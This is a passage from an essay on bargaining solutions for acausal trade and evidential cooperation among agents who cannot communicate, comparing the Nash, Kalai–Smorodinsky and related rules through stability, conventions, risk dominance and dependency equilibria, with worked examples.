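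Treutlein thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky result is wrong, because players 1 and 2 would have got a third each if their goals had differed from each other. But if 99 players shared one goal and a single player had another, the Nash solution would give 99 per cent of the surplus to the shared goal. That seems reasonable if the 99 are separate civilisations, each with its own resources to offer, but much less so if they are parts of one civilisation that has split itself up. Both solutions treat players alike whatever they contribute, so each gives the same result in both cases.

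Treutlein's prior weights for bargains between types help with part of this problem. If a randomly chosen agent has a two-thirds chance of holding the shared goal, that goal gets two-thirds of the surplus, no matter how many types we divide its holders into.

Most goals will partly overlap. Suppose each unit spent on player 1's goal is worth a fraction *s* of a unit to player 2, and vice versa. The Nash solution devotes two-thirds of the surplus to these two goals, whatever *s* is. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution devotes 2/(3 + *s*), which is two-thirds when the goals have nothing in common, 57 per cent when *s* is one-half, and half when the goals are identical. In this example, agents only have to agree on how many of them there are to use the Nash solution, but must also agree on how similar their goals are to use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

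### Renegotiating a part of the deal

Another argument for the Nash solution applies only when there are more than two parties. In 1988 Terje Lensberg proposed that if some parties' payoffs are fixed and the others bargain again over what remains, using the same rule, those others should get the same payoffs as before.

Suppose A, B and C share 120 units, and C has no use for more than 60. The Nash solution gives them 40 each. If we fix A's share at 40, B and C have 80 left to share, and the Nash solution again gives them 40 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A and B 48 each and C 24. But if we fix A's share at 48, B and C have 72 left, of which B could get at most 72 and C at most 60, so the same solution gives them about 39.3 and 32.7. C would therefore insist on dividing the 72 units again, and B would object.

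Lensberg proved that only the Nash solution passes this test, is efficient, treats the parties alike and does not depend on the units used to measure payoffs. His test replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Treutlein finds the test very appealing. It also suits agents who know only part of the universe, since a few of them could check their own terms while taking everyone else's payoffs as given.

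### When some of the parties do better alone

Lensberg's test lets a subgroup renegotiate only what is left after everyone else has received their share. A subgroup that walks away owes the others nothing. The core consists of the outcomes from which no subgroup could break away and make all its members better off. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can lie outside it. In his example, each of three players chooses an option that contributes something to all three:

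| | Selfish option | Option for players 1 and 2 | Option for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Player 3** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

If all are selfish, they get 3 each. Players 1 and 2 can help player 3 a lot at little cost, but player 3 can hardly help them at all. Every rule below therefore has players 1 and 2 put some weight on the last option, while player 3 stays selfish:

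| Rule | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.5, 4.5, 5 |
| Nash | 4.33, 4.33, 5.67 |
| Largest unweighted sum | 4, 4, 7 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3 | 5, 5, 3 |

All three players gain under each of the first four rules, but players 1 and 2 would do better by leaving player 3 out. The equal-gains row corresponds to Oesterheld's proposal if we can compare the players' utilities, and it is also unstable. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core, but player 3 gains nothing by joining.

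This seems to conflict with Oesterheld's advice to help agents who can't return the favour. But in the circle of three, anyone who stops giving should expect to stop receiving, whereas here nobody outside the pair gives players 1 and 2 anything they would mind losing. His advice is sound if the agents who help you would treat you as you treat those who can't help you, so an agent has to judge whether any such helpers exist.

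Breaking away is also harder without communication. Players 1 and 2 can't arrange to leave together, so each has to infer that the other will choose the same subgroup. This inference is easy with three players, but 20 players could form more than a million different groups. If cooperation among everyone is unstable, each agent has to work out which smaller group the others will join.

### When cooperation harms an outsider

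In another of Treutlein's examples, player 3 benefits when the other two are selfish:

| | Selfish option | Option for players 1 and 2 | Option for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |

Player 3's only sensible option gives him 5 and the others nothing. If all three players act selfishly, the payoffs are therefore (5, 5, 15). If players 1 and 2 both choose the option that benefits everyone, the payoffs are (6, 6, 17), which is better for all three and is the Nash bargaining solution with the selfish outcome as the disagreement point. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by both choosing the middle option, which leaves player 3 with 5.

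If we assume that anyone outside a breakaway group stays selfish, no outcome is stable. A stable deal has to pay player 1 or player 2 at least 8, since otherwise both would leave. It must also pay the other one at least 5 and player 3 at least 15, since each could get that alone if the rest were selfish. But a deal that meets those two minimums can pay the remaining player no more than about 7.1. (Treutlein requires 8 for both players, which is more than his definition demands, but reaches the same conclusion.)

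Player 3's claim to 15 depends on the other two remaining selfish when they have good reason to cooperate. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using selfishness as the disagreement point. He prefers his worst-case default, which allows for outsiders forming groups. Under that default, player 3 can count on only 5, and (8, 8, 5) is stable.

With this assumption about outsiders, he proves that the core is never empty when utilities are additive. The assumption makes this a weaker form of stability, because a group that expects worse treatment from outsiders has fewer reasons to leave. Without additive utilities, the core can be empty. Suppose three people can divide $100 by majority vote. Under any division, the two who get least have at most $67 between them, so they could vote to share the whole $100 instead.

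The parties may know that a stable outcome exists without knowing how to find one. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution will be stable if they measure it from his worst-case default, but his examples count against this. In the first, that default is still (3, 3, 3), so the Nash solution is the same unstable deal as before. In the second, the default is (5, 5, 5) and the Nash solution is (7, 7, 11), although players 1 and 2 can get 8 each. A default already in the core would solve the problem, but no deal could then make everyone better off, so the parties would already have to find the deal itself when choosing the default.

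### Threats as limits

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, subtract what each individual would get without a deal, as Nash did, but treat the threats of larger groups as limits on the deal. They rule out every outcome that some group would reject, then choose the remaining outcome with the largest product of gains. A group's threat affects the deal only if the group would otherwise leave. Any group that breaks away must divide its payoffs by the same rule, which restricts what it can credibly threaten.

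In the first of the three-player examples, players 1 and 2 would get 5 each by leaving together, so they reject any deal that gives them both less than 5. But one of them can get less, because a group leaves only if all its members gain. If we take each player's individual payoff without a deal to be 3, the rule picks both (5, 4, 3.67) and (4, 5, 3.67). Player 3 now gains something, but players 1 and 2 have no way to tell which of them should accept 4.

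The same thing happens with the $100. Any two people would split it equally, so if the division is 50, 50 and 0, the person with nothing can't offer either of the others more than 50. All three divisions of this kind therefore survive. Vohra and Ray accept that their solution can have several outcomes, and having more than one matters less to people who can talk.

Groups can also fall apart because outsiders benefit from them. In an example about pollution, Vohra and Ray consider three countries, each of which benefits from every unit of pollution control wherever it happens. If the countries are equal, their payoffs are:

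| Who cooperates | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.67 each |
| Two countries | 2.89 each, and 3.50 for the third |
| All three | 3.46 each |

If one country leaves, the other two still do better together than apart, so the one that left gets 3.50 instead of the 3.46 it would get by staying. The other two could pay a single country to stay, but there isn't enough to pay all three, so the agreement fails even though it would produce the highest total.

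Similar countries would have a reason to stay. If another country also left, each would get 2.67, so leaving is a bad choice for a country that thinks its partners have more than about a 4 per cent chance of reasoning the same way. But similarity doesn't always hold a large group together. In the first three-player example, it helps players 1 and 2 leave at the same time.

### Would prices replace bargaining?

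In some economies, large numbers of traders leave almost nothing to bargain over. Suppose every A owns one unit of wine and every B one unit of bread, and *w* units of wine with *b* units of bread are worth √(*wb*) to anyone. With one A and one B, any division of the wine and bread is stable, because wine or bread alone is worth nothing. With two As and two Bs, a deal that gives the As 30 per cent of the wine and bread is not stable. Two As and one B get 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3 under that deal, but could get √2, or about 1.41, by trading only among themselves.

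| Number of As and of Bs | Share for the As in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0–100% |
| 2 of each | 41–59% |
| 10 of each | 48.7–51.3% |
| 100 of each | 49.9–50.1% |

As the numbers grow, the range shrinks towards half each, which is what everyone would get by trading wine for bread at a price of one to one. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a general version in 1963. If we keep adding identical copies of every trader, the only deals that remain in the core are those that trading at market prices could produce. In 1964 Robert Aumann showed that with a continuum of traders, each too small to affect the whole, the core and the market outcomes are exactly the same. Traders who couldn't talk might then work out the prices separately, although some economies have more than one set of market prices.

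These results assume that people care only about the goods they consume themselves, and that a group can leave with its own goods and not depend on anyone outside. Neither assumption holds in ECL. In a version of Treutlein's trade example with a million Alices and a million Bobs, every Bob cares about Bob's goals everywhere, so a unit that an Alice spends on those goals benefits all the Bobs equally. No Bob can therefore attract help away from the others by offering better terms.

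The core therefore doesn't shrink, and every deal from *x* = 1.25 to *x* = 2.5 stays in it whether there is one Alice or a million. Suppose a group of Alices and Bobs leaves an efficient deal and everyone else becomes selfish. All the Alices have the same payoff, whether or not they left, and so do all the Bobs. If everyone who left had gained, everyone in the universe would have gained, and the original deal would not have been efficient. A group of only Alices or only Bobs has nobody to trade with, so it can't gain by leaving.

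### Infinitely many parties

Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents, although he thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. With infinitely many Alices and Bobs, the total payoff can be infinite whether or not they cooperate. The gain from cooperating is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. As a result, a weighted sum can't rank the two outcomes, and the Nash solution can't be calculated because it multiplies the parties' gains.

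Averages avoid infinite totals, but they depend on the order in which one counts. Suppose there are infinitely many universes whose inhabitants want paperclips and infinitely many whose inhabitants want thumbtacks. If we list them alternately, half want paperclips. If we list two paperclip universes for each thumbtack universe, two-thirds do. Both lists include every universe. In the example of players who share a goal, that goal would get half the surplus under the first list and two-thirds under the second. Within a single infinite space, agents could count everyone inside larger and larger spheres and see whether the proportions approach fixed values. This method can't combine separate universes, because there are no distances between them.

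Aumann's theorem also has infinitely many traders, but his model includes a measure that specifies what fraction of them any group contains. Agents in an infinite multiverse would have to agree on such a measure before they could apply the Nash solution with prior weights. Those with common goals would prefer a measure that gave these goals more weight.

Values may also form a continuum. Each exact set of values could then have a probability of zero, so the agents would have to weight ranges of values instead of separate types. Treutlein thinks solving the problem of infinite totals would probably leave his conclusions intact, but he is more worried about the continuum. Dividing it into a finite number of clusters might give roughly the same model, or the general case might raise entirely new problems.

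The number of clusters matters even in a finite population. An agent can ignore its losses at home only if it expects a great many others of each type it trades with. If there are nearly as many types as agents, it expects only about one of each, however large the universe is. It may then face something closer to a bargain among a few parties, in which its own sacrifice counts as much as the help it gets from any other party.

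## Proposals for a single canonical solution

Parties who cannot communicate could coordinate much more easily if there were one canonical solution that each could work out alone and expect the others to use. "Canonical" could mean three things. A solution might be uniquely rational, so that anyone who used a different one would be making a mistake. It might be what any reasonable process leads to, whether haggling, arbitration or the slow growth of a custom. Or it might be the solution that independent reasoners are most likely to find first.

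The last meaning is the weakest, but it would be enough for two strangers to settle on the same terms if reasoners were very likely to find the same solution and both strangers knew it. A solution can be the most common choice and still not be common enough. If 40 per cent of reasoners find the Nash solution first and at most 20 per cent find any other single rule first, two reasoners picked at random will both use the Nash solution only 16 per cent of the time.

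### Would strangers find the Nash solution first?

Treutlein thinks agents who cannot negotiate might all settle on the Nash bargaining solution. It is simple, and it follows from several different sets of conditions and several models of bargaining. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has less support of both kinds, and he finds its conditions for more than two parties contrived. He also expects that solutions economists here have thought of are more likely than others to occur to reasoners elsewhere.

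As evidence, he reports that searches on Google Scholar consistently found more than ten times as many papers for the Nash solution. He concedes that Nash has the more famous name and published first. Most of the papers' authors also learned the solution from earlier papers, so these aren't independent discoveries. Older history is a better test of independent discovery. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described a process of concessions, which Harsanyi later showed leads to the Nash solution. But Howard Raiffa had suggested the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by 1953, two decades before Kalai and Smorodinsky, so people have come up with both rules more than once.

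Even with a good record on Earth, the argument would still depend on the assumption that if one agent looks for plausible conditions and finds some, the others will look too and find the same ones. Treutlein admits that this assumption is a guess about psychology.

A slight change in the feasible set or the disagreement point changes the Nash solution only slightly, so two agents who describe their problem a little differently will still aim at similar deals. This helps Alice and Bob, whose contributions add up, but not Bill and Jack, whose slips have to match exactly. Treutlein believes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same property.

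### One price for both parties

A more ambitious argument treats acausal trade like ordinary trade and derives the Nash solution from a price. Let *x* be A's gain from a deal and *y* be B's, and let the price *p* be the number of units of B's utility that one unit of A's is worth. The deal and the price must meet two criteria:

- The books balance, meaning that the two gains are worth the same at that price: *px* = *y*.
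- No other feasible deal has a higher total value at that price.

Only the Nash solution meets both conditions, making the weighted gains *px* and *y* equal and their total as large as possible. If a deal meets both, its total is 2*y*, so any other deal, with gains *x*′ and *y*′, has a total *px*′ + *y*′ of at most 2*y*. Two numbers with a given sum have their largest product when they are equal, so *px*′*y*′ is at most *y*², which equals *pxy*. Dividing by *p* shows that *x*′*y*′ is no larger than *xy*, so the deal maximizes the product of the gains, as the Nash solution requires.

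The argument also works in reverse. At the Nash solution, a price of *y*/*x* makes the two gains equal in value. If some other deal had a higher total value at that price, a small step towards it would raise the product of the gains, but the Nash solution already maximizes that product.

In the 100-unit problem, (50, 50) passes when a unit for A is worth the same as a unit for B. At (66.7, 33.3), the two shares have equal value only if a unit for A is worth half a unit for B. The deal's total value is then 66.7, but (50, 50) would be worth 75, so (66.7, 33.3) fails.

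The argument is appealing because it derives the conversion rate instead of assuming it. It is less convincing as an account of supply and demand, because it balances what traders gain rather than what they hand over, as ordinary markets do. If Alice and Bob traded at a market price, the help they gave each other would have equal value when each spent about 1.67 units on Bob's goals. Alice would get 11.67 and Bob 3.65, compared with about 11.3 and 3.85 under the Nash solution. Someone who took the comparison with markets literally would therefore prepare for a different deal. The argument also requires the parties to know the disagreement point already, and it isn't clear how to extend it to three or more parties.

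### Bargaining over the rule

If reasonable people can defend several rules, each side will tend to defend the one that favours it most. Nalebuff (2019) describes a negotiation between his own side and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients cheaply enough to save $5 million. People can judge a split of such savings in several ways, such as by how much each side gives up relative to its ideal outcome. When these ways disagree, Nalebuff expects each side to pick the one that favours it, and he sees the same problem in the choice between Nash's conditions and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

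One response is to let the parties bargain by proposing rules, as in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986). Each party names a rule and claims what that rule would give it. If no outcome satisfies both claims, the parties discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it claimed. They then apply the same two rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeat.

In the 100-unit problem, suppose A proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B the Nash solution. A claims 66.7 and B claims 50. Removing outcomes that give A more than 66.7 lowers his best possible gain, so his rule gives him only 57.1 in the next round. It then gives him 53.3 and 51.6, and his claim keeps falling towards 50. B's claim stays at 50 because the Nash solution doesn't change when outcomes it didn't select are removed. A would have done as well by proposing the Nash solution. Van Damme showed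 that the procedure leads to the Nash solution in equilibrium, provided that the parties can propose only rules that meet certain standard conditions.

Without that restriction, A could propose a version of the Nash solution that gave his own gain extra weight. He could then claim 66.7 in every round while B went on claiming 50. The procedure is also open to dispute because it favors rules whose solutions stay the same when options are removed, which is nearly the property that Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected.

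*Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes another procedure, in which players can revise their claims or issue an ultimatum. It produces the Nash solution if the players can't make any revisions and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can make all of them. *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints* (Hu and Rocheteau, 2020) analyses a game in which a buyer with limited means negotiates with a seller over a bundle of goods. Settling everything in one round leads to the Nash solution. Dividing the bundle into infinitely many tiny deals leads to a solution that Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which in its simplest form gives both sides equal gains. Two silent parties could each work through any of these procedures alone, but they would first have to choose the same one.

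### What populations settle on

Agents can settle on a division by custom, without agreeing on a procedure. In Peyton Young's 1993 model, members of two large populations meet in pairs and play the demand game. Each looks at a sample of past claims by the other population and makes the claim that would have done best against them. Occasionally someone makes a mistake. In the long run, the populations spend nearly all their time at the division that takes the most mistakes to dislodge.

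Suppose that As and Bs play the 100-unit problem and the custom is (66.7, 33.3). If some Bs mistakenly claim one unit too many, an A who asks for his usual share sometimes gets nothing. One unit is 1.5 per cent of his share, so he does better to ask for one unit less once 1.5 per cent of the Bs in his sample have made this mistake. One unit is 3 per cent of a B's share, so a B gives way only when 3 per cent of As ask for too much. The custom therefore tends to shift in the Bs' favour. The custom (50, 50), which is also the Nash solution, lasts longest because it changes only when 2 per cent of one side make mistakes, a higher threshold than for any other division.

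Memory affects the result too. If As sample twice as many past bargains as Bs do, it takes twice as many mistakes to shift them, and the lasting custom becomes (66.7, 33.3).

In 1998 Young found a different answer for contract games, where people get nothing unless they name exactly the same deal. The hardest custom to dislodge in these games is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A small change in what the Bs ask for no longer persuades an A to ask for slightly less. He abandons the custom only if enough Bs name another contract, and the contract that pays him 100 requires the fewest. From (50, 50), he switches to it if a third of the Bs name it. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, (66.7, 33.3), either side switches to its favourite contract only if 40 per cent of the other side name it by mistake.

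The kind of mistake people make matters as well, as Hwang, Lim and colleagues show in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*. They compare four processes for contract games. One of these leads to a new rule, the Logit solution, which maximises the Nash product after an adjustment for each side's best possible payoff. Applying the four rules to the 100-unit problem gives:

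| Mistakes | Lasting rule | Deal | Deal after doubling B's numbers, in the original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (66.7, 33.3) | (66.7, 33.3) |
| Equally likely, but people never ask for too little | Nash | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| Costly ones are rarer | Logit | (50, 50) | (63.4, 36.6) |
| Costly ones are rarer, and people never ask for too little | Equal gains | (50, 50) | (66.7, 33.3) |

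In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, people made mistakes less often when they stood to lose more by them, and 83 per cent of the departures from the best reply could have been attempts to get more. This suggests that equal gains is the most likely custom, although the experiments were too short to test what happens in the long run. The result is awkward for parties with no common unit. The last two rules in the table depend on the scale of B's numbers because those processes measure A's and B's losses from mistakes on a single scale.

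The Nash solution does better in demand games, where people who ask for too little still get what they asked for. Three of the same four kinds of mistake lead to it there, and the fourth leads to a more equal outcome. But Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003), in *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, found that whether an outcome lasts also depends on how people learn. Two civilisations that developed customs this way could easily have different ones, depending on how much their ancestors lost from a mismatch and which mistakes they tended to make.

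### The cheapest norm to sustain

Perhaps societies come to favour whichever norm is easiest to uphold. Tatur develops this idea in *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems*, beginning with an example in which two people are making a good worth $1. Either can steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. If the norm gives one of them only 30 cents, he gains 30 cents by stealing, so stopping him takes a penalty of at least 30 cents. Under an even split, a penalty of 10 cents is enough. If larger penalties cost society more, the even split costs least to enforce.

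Tatur then lets people try to grab any share they like. In the following example, the first person's utility is proportional to money and the second's is the square root of money.

| Enforcement | Cheapest norm | First person's share |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed penalty for a theft worth 60 cents | Equal money | 50 cents |
| Every grab is equally likely to end the cooperation | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62 cents |
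| Larger grabs are more likely to end it, and tiny ones almost never do | Nash | 67 cents |

With the second kind of enforcement, someone who grabs at all may as well grab the whole dollar. His temptation therefore depends on the ratio of his share to the best he could get, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes this ratio the same for everyone. The third kind only has to deter small grabs, so each person's temptation depends on the percentage by which a little more money would raise his utility. The Nash solution makes these percentages equal.

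These three norms are not the only possible ones, because Tatur's main theorem implies that any share between 50 and about 71 cents for the first person is the easiest norm to maintain under some form of enforcement. If both people had the same attitude to risk, only the even split would remain. The theorem therefore supports a single answer only when symmetry already gives one.

### Does rationality require symmetry?

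In a 1959 article, Schelling urged game theorists to abandon symmetry as a requirement, arguing that two parties in identical positions can reasonably expect unequal shares. If both expect an 80–20 split of 100 units, the one who claims 80 and the one who claims 20 are each making the best choice available, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Schelling accepted that symmetry can draw people's expectations together, but he thought it was one focal point among many and that a strong enough cue could displace it.

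In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general theory meant to pick one equilibrium in every game. It uses payoff dominance, which rejects an equilibrium if another is better for everyone. It also uses risk dominance, which compares how confident players must be that the others will aim for each equilibrium before aiming for it is worthwhile.

In the first section, Bill and Jack had to both write "knife exchange", which gains Bill 14 and Jack 4, or both write "ball exchange", which gains Bill 6 and Jack 7. Bill should write "knife exchange" if he thinks the chance that Jack will write it is more than 30 per cent. Jack should write it if he thinks the chance that Bill will is more than 64 per cent. For the ball exchange, the thresholds are 70 per cent for Bill and 36 per cent for Jack. The knife exchange requires less confidence in total (94 against 106), so it is risk dominant.

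A quick way to find the risk-dominant equilibrium is to multiply what each player would lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone, then pick the equilibrium with the larger product. The knife exchange gives 14 × 4 = 56 and the ball exchange gives 6 × 7 = 42. When both players get nothing from a mismatch, these are the Nash products. Risk dominance therefore gives parties who can't communicate a new reason to use the Nash solution, based on their uncertainty about what the other will choose.

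The two principles can conflict, however. Suppose that two players get 10 each if both write "High", a player who writes "High" alone gets nothing, and a player who writes "Low" always gets 8. Payoff dominance favours High, but risk dominance favours Low, because writing "High" is worthwhile only for a player who is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will write it too. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in 1988, but by 1995 Harsanyi had proposed a theory that relied on risk dominance instead. Two strangers could hardly count on adopting the same version of the theory when one of its founders changed his mind about which principle to use.

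Their theory also ignores the players' names, which is a problem when the positions are symmetrical. In Schelling's coin game, matching on heads paid A $3 and B $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. If the players must be treated alike, neither outcome can be the solution, so each player has to randomise, choosing his own favourite with probability 0.6. They would match 48 per cent of the time and average $1.20 each. In Schelling's sample, most people in both roles said heads. At those rates, an A would average about $1.66 and a B about $1.25, so even the Bs did better by following an arbitrary convention that favoured the As.

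### Superrationality beyond symmetric games

*Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) is another attempt at a general theory, and it uses the idea of temperature from physics. It tries to extend Hofstadter's reasoning, in which similar players all cooperate, to games where the players' positions differ. The proposal is for players who can read each other's programs, and it has two parts.

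The first part rules out fragile equilibria. Each player gives every option a probability proportional to *e*<sup>(expected payoff ÷ *T*)</sup>. When the "temperature" *T* is high, players choose almost at random. As it falls towards zero, they nearly always choose the best option, and they make bad mistakes far more rarely than slight ones. Kosoy keeps only the outcomes that remain in this limit.

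This isn't enough by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players could use programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves with probability *p* and defect against everyone else. Such a pair is stable for any *p* above zero, so both players could be stuck cooperating only one time in ten. Each program contains an endless series of threats: to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability *p*, to defect against anyone who doesn't make that threat, and so on.

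The second part ends the series early. At level one, each player chooses a policy for responding to the other's move, and the payoffs depend on where the two policies settle when they keep responding to each other. At level two, players choose responses to those policies. Kosoy believes, but doesn't prove, that the only level-one result in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation. In that result, each player's policy is to copy the other's move, except for a tiny chance of answering defection with cooperation. That chance lets the two policies escape mutual defection, and once both players cooperate, they keep cooperating.

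In reply to a question from Stuart Armstrong, Kosoy said that the result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If taking turns to exploit each other would give a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation, these policies are no longer an equilibrium. The method always yields at least one equilibrium, but Kosoy leaves open whether the results are efficient and whether they stop changing as one adds levels. The proposal also includes no result for games with several ways to cooperate, where parties would most need one.

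### Why correlation doesn't choose the terms

In acausal trade, each party treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. This evidence might also indicate which deal to choose, and Spohn's dependency equilibrium provides a way to test that idea. In a dependency equilibrium, each player's action is the best one given what it indicates about the other players' actions.

A technical problem arises if everyone is certain of the outcome, because an action with zero probability indicates nothing. Spohn therefore considers a sequence of beliefs that give every action at least a small probability and approach certainty. The comparison between actions has to hold in the limit.

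That step is why every improvement on a Nash equilibrium qualifies. Take any Nash equilibrium and any deal that is at least as good for everyone. Now consider the belief that everyone follows the deal with probability 99 per cent and that everyone plays the Nash equilibrium with probability 1 per cent. A player who departs from the deal learns that he is in the second case. The best he can then get is his payoff in the Nash equilibrium, which is no more than the deal gives him, so he prefers the deal. The same is true if the 1 per cent becomes 0.1 per cent, and so on towards zero. (If the Nash equilibrium leaves some actions unused, they need an even smaller probability of their own.)

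Spohn proved this for two players. Treutlein extended it to any number of players who are unsure of each other's values, and to bargaining over a continuous range of deals. The result resembles the folk theorems that explain why repeated games have so many equilibria.

In Alice and Bob's trade, Alice might believe that Bob will spend 1.5 units on her goals if she spends exactly 1.5 on his, and will otherwise keep everything. Spending 1.5 is then her best choice. The same argument works if both amounts are 2. It even supports wasteful deals. If Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's goals and Bob spends 3 on hers, she gets 11 and he gets about 3.86, although an efficient deal could give her 11 and him 4.

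The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore qualifies, as does the Nash solution. Some correlation between the players' actions is necessary, because Treutlein shows that only Nash equilibria remain if the actions are independent. But from perfect correlation, Alice could infer only that Bob will do his part of whatever deal their shared belief describes.

Treutlein considers the assumption of a shared belief too strong for agents who have no repeated contact and can't simulate each other. If Alice's belief centres on 1.5 units and Bob's on 2, she expects to get 12 and he expects 4. They get 11.5 and about 3.73 instead, which is still more than each would have alone.
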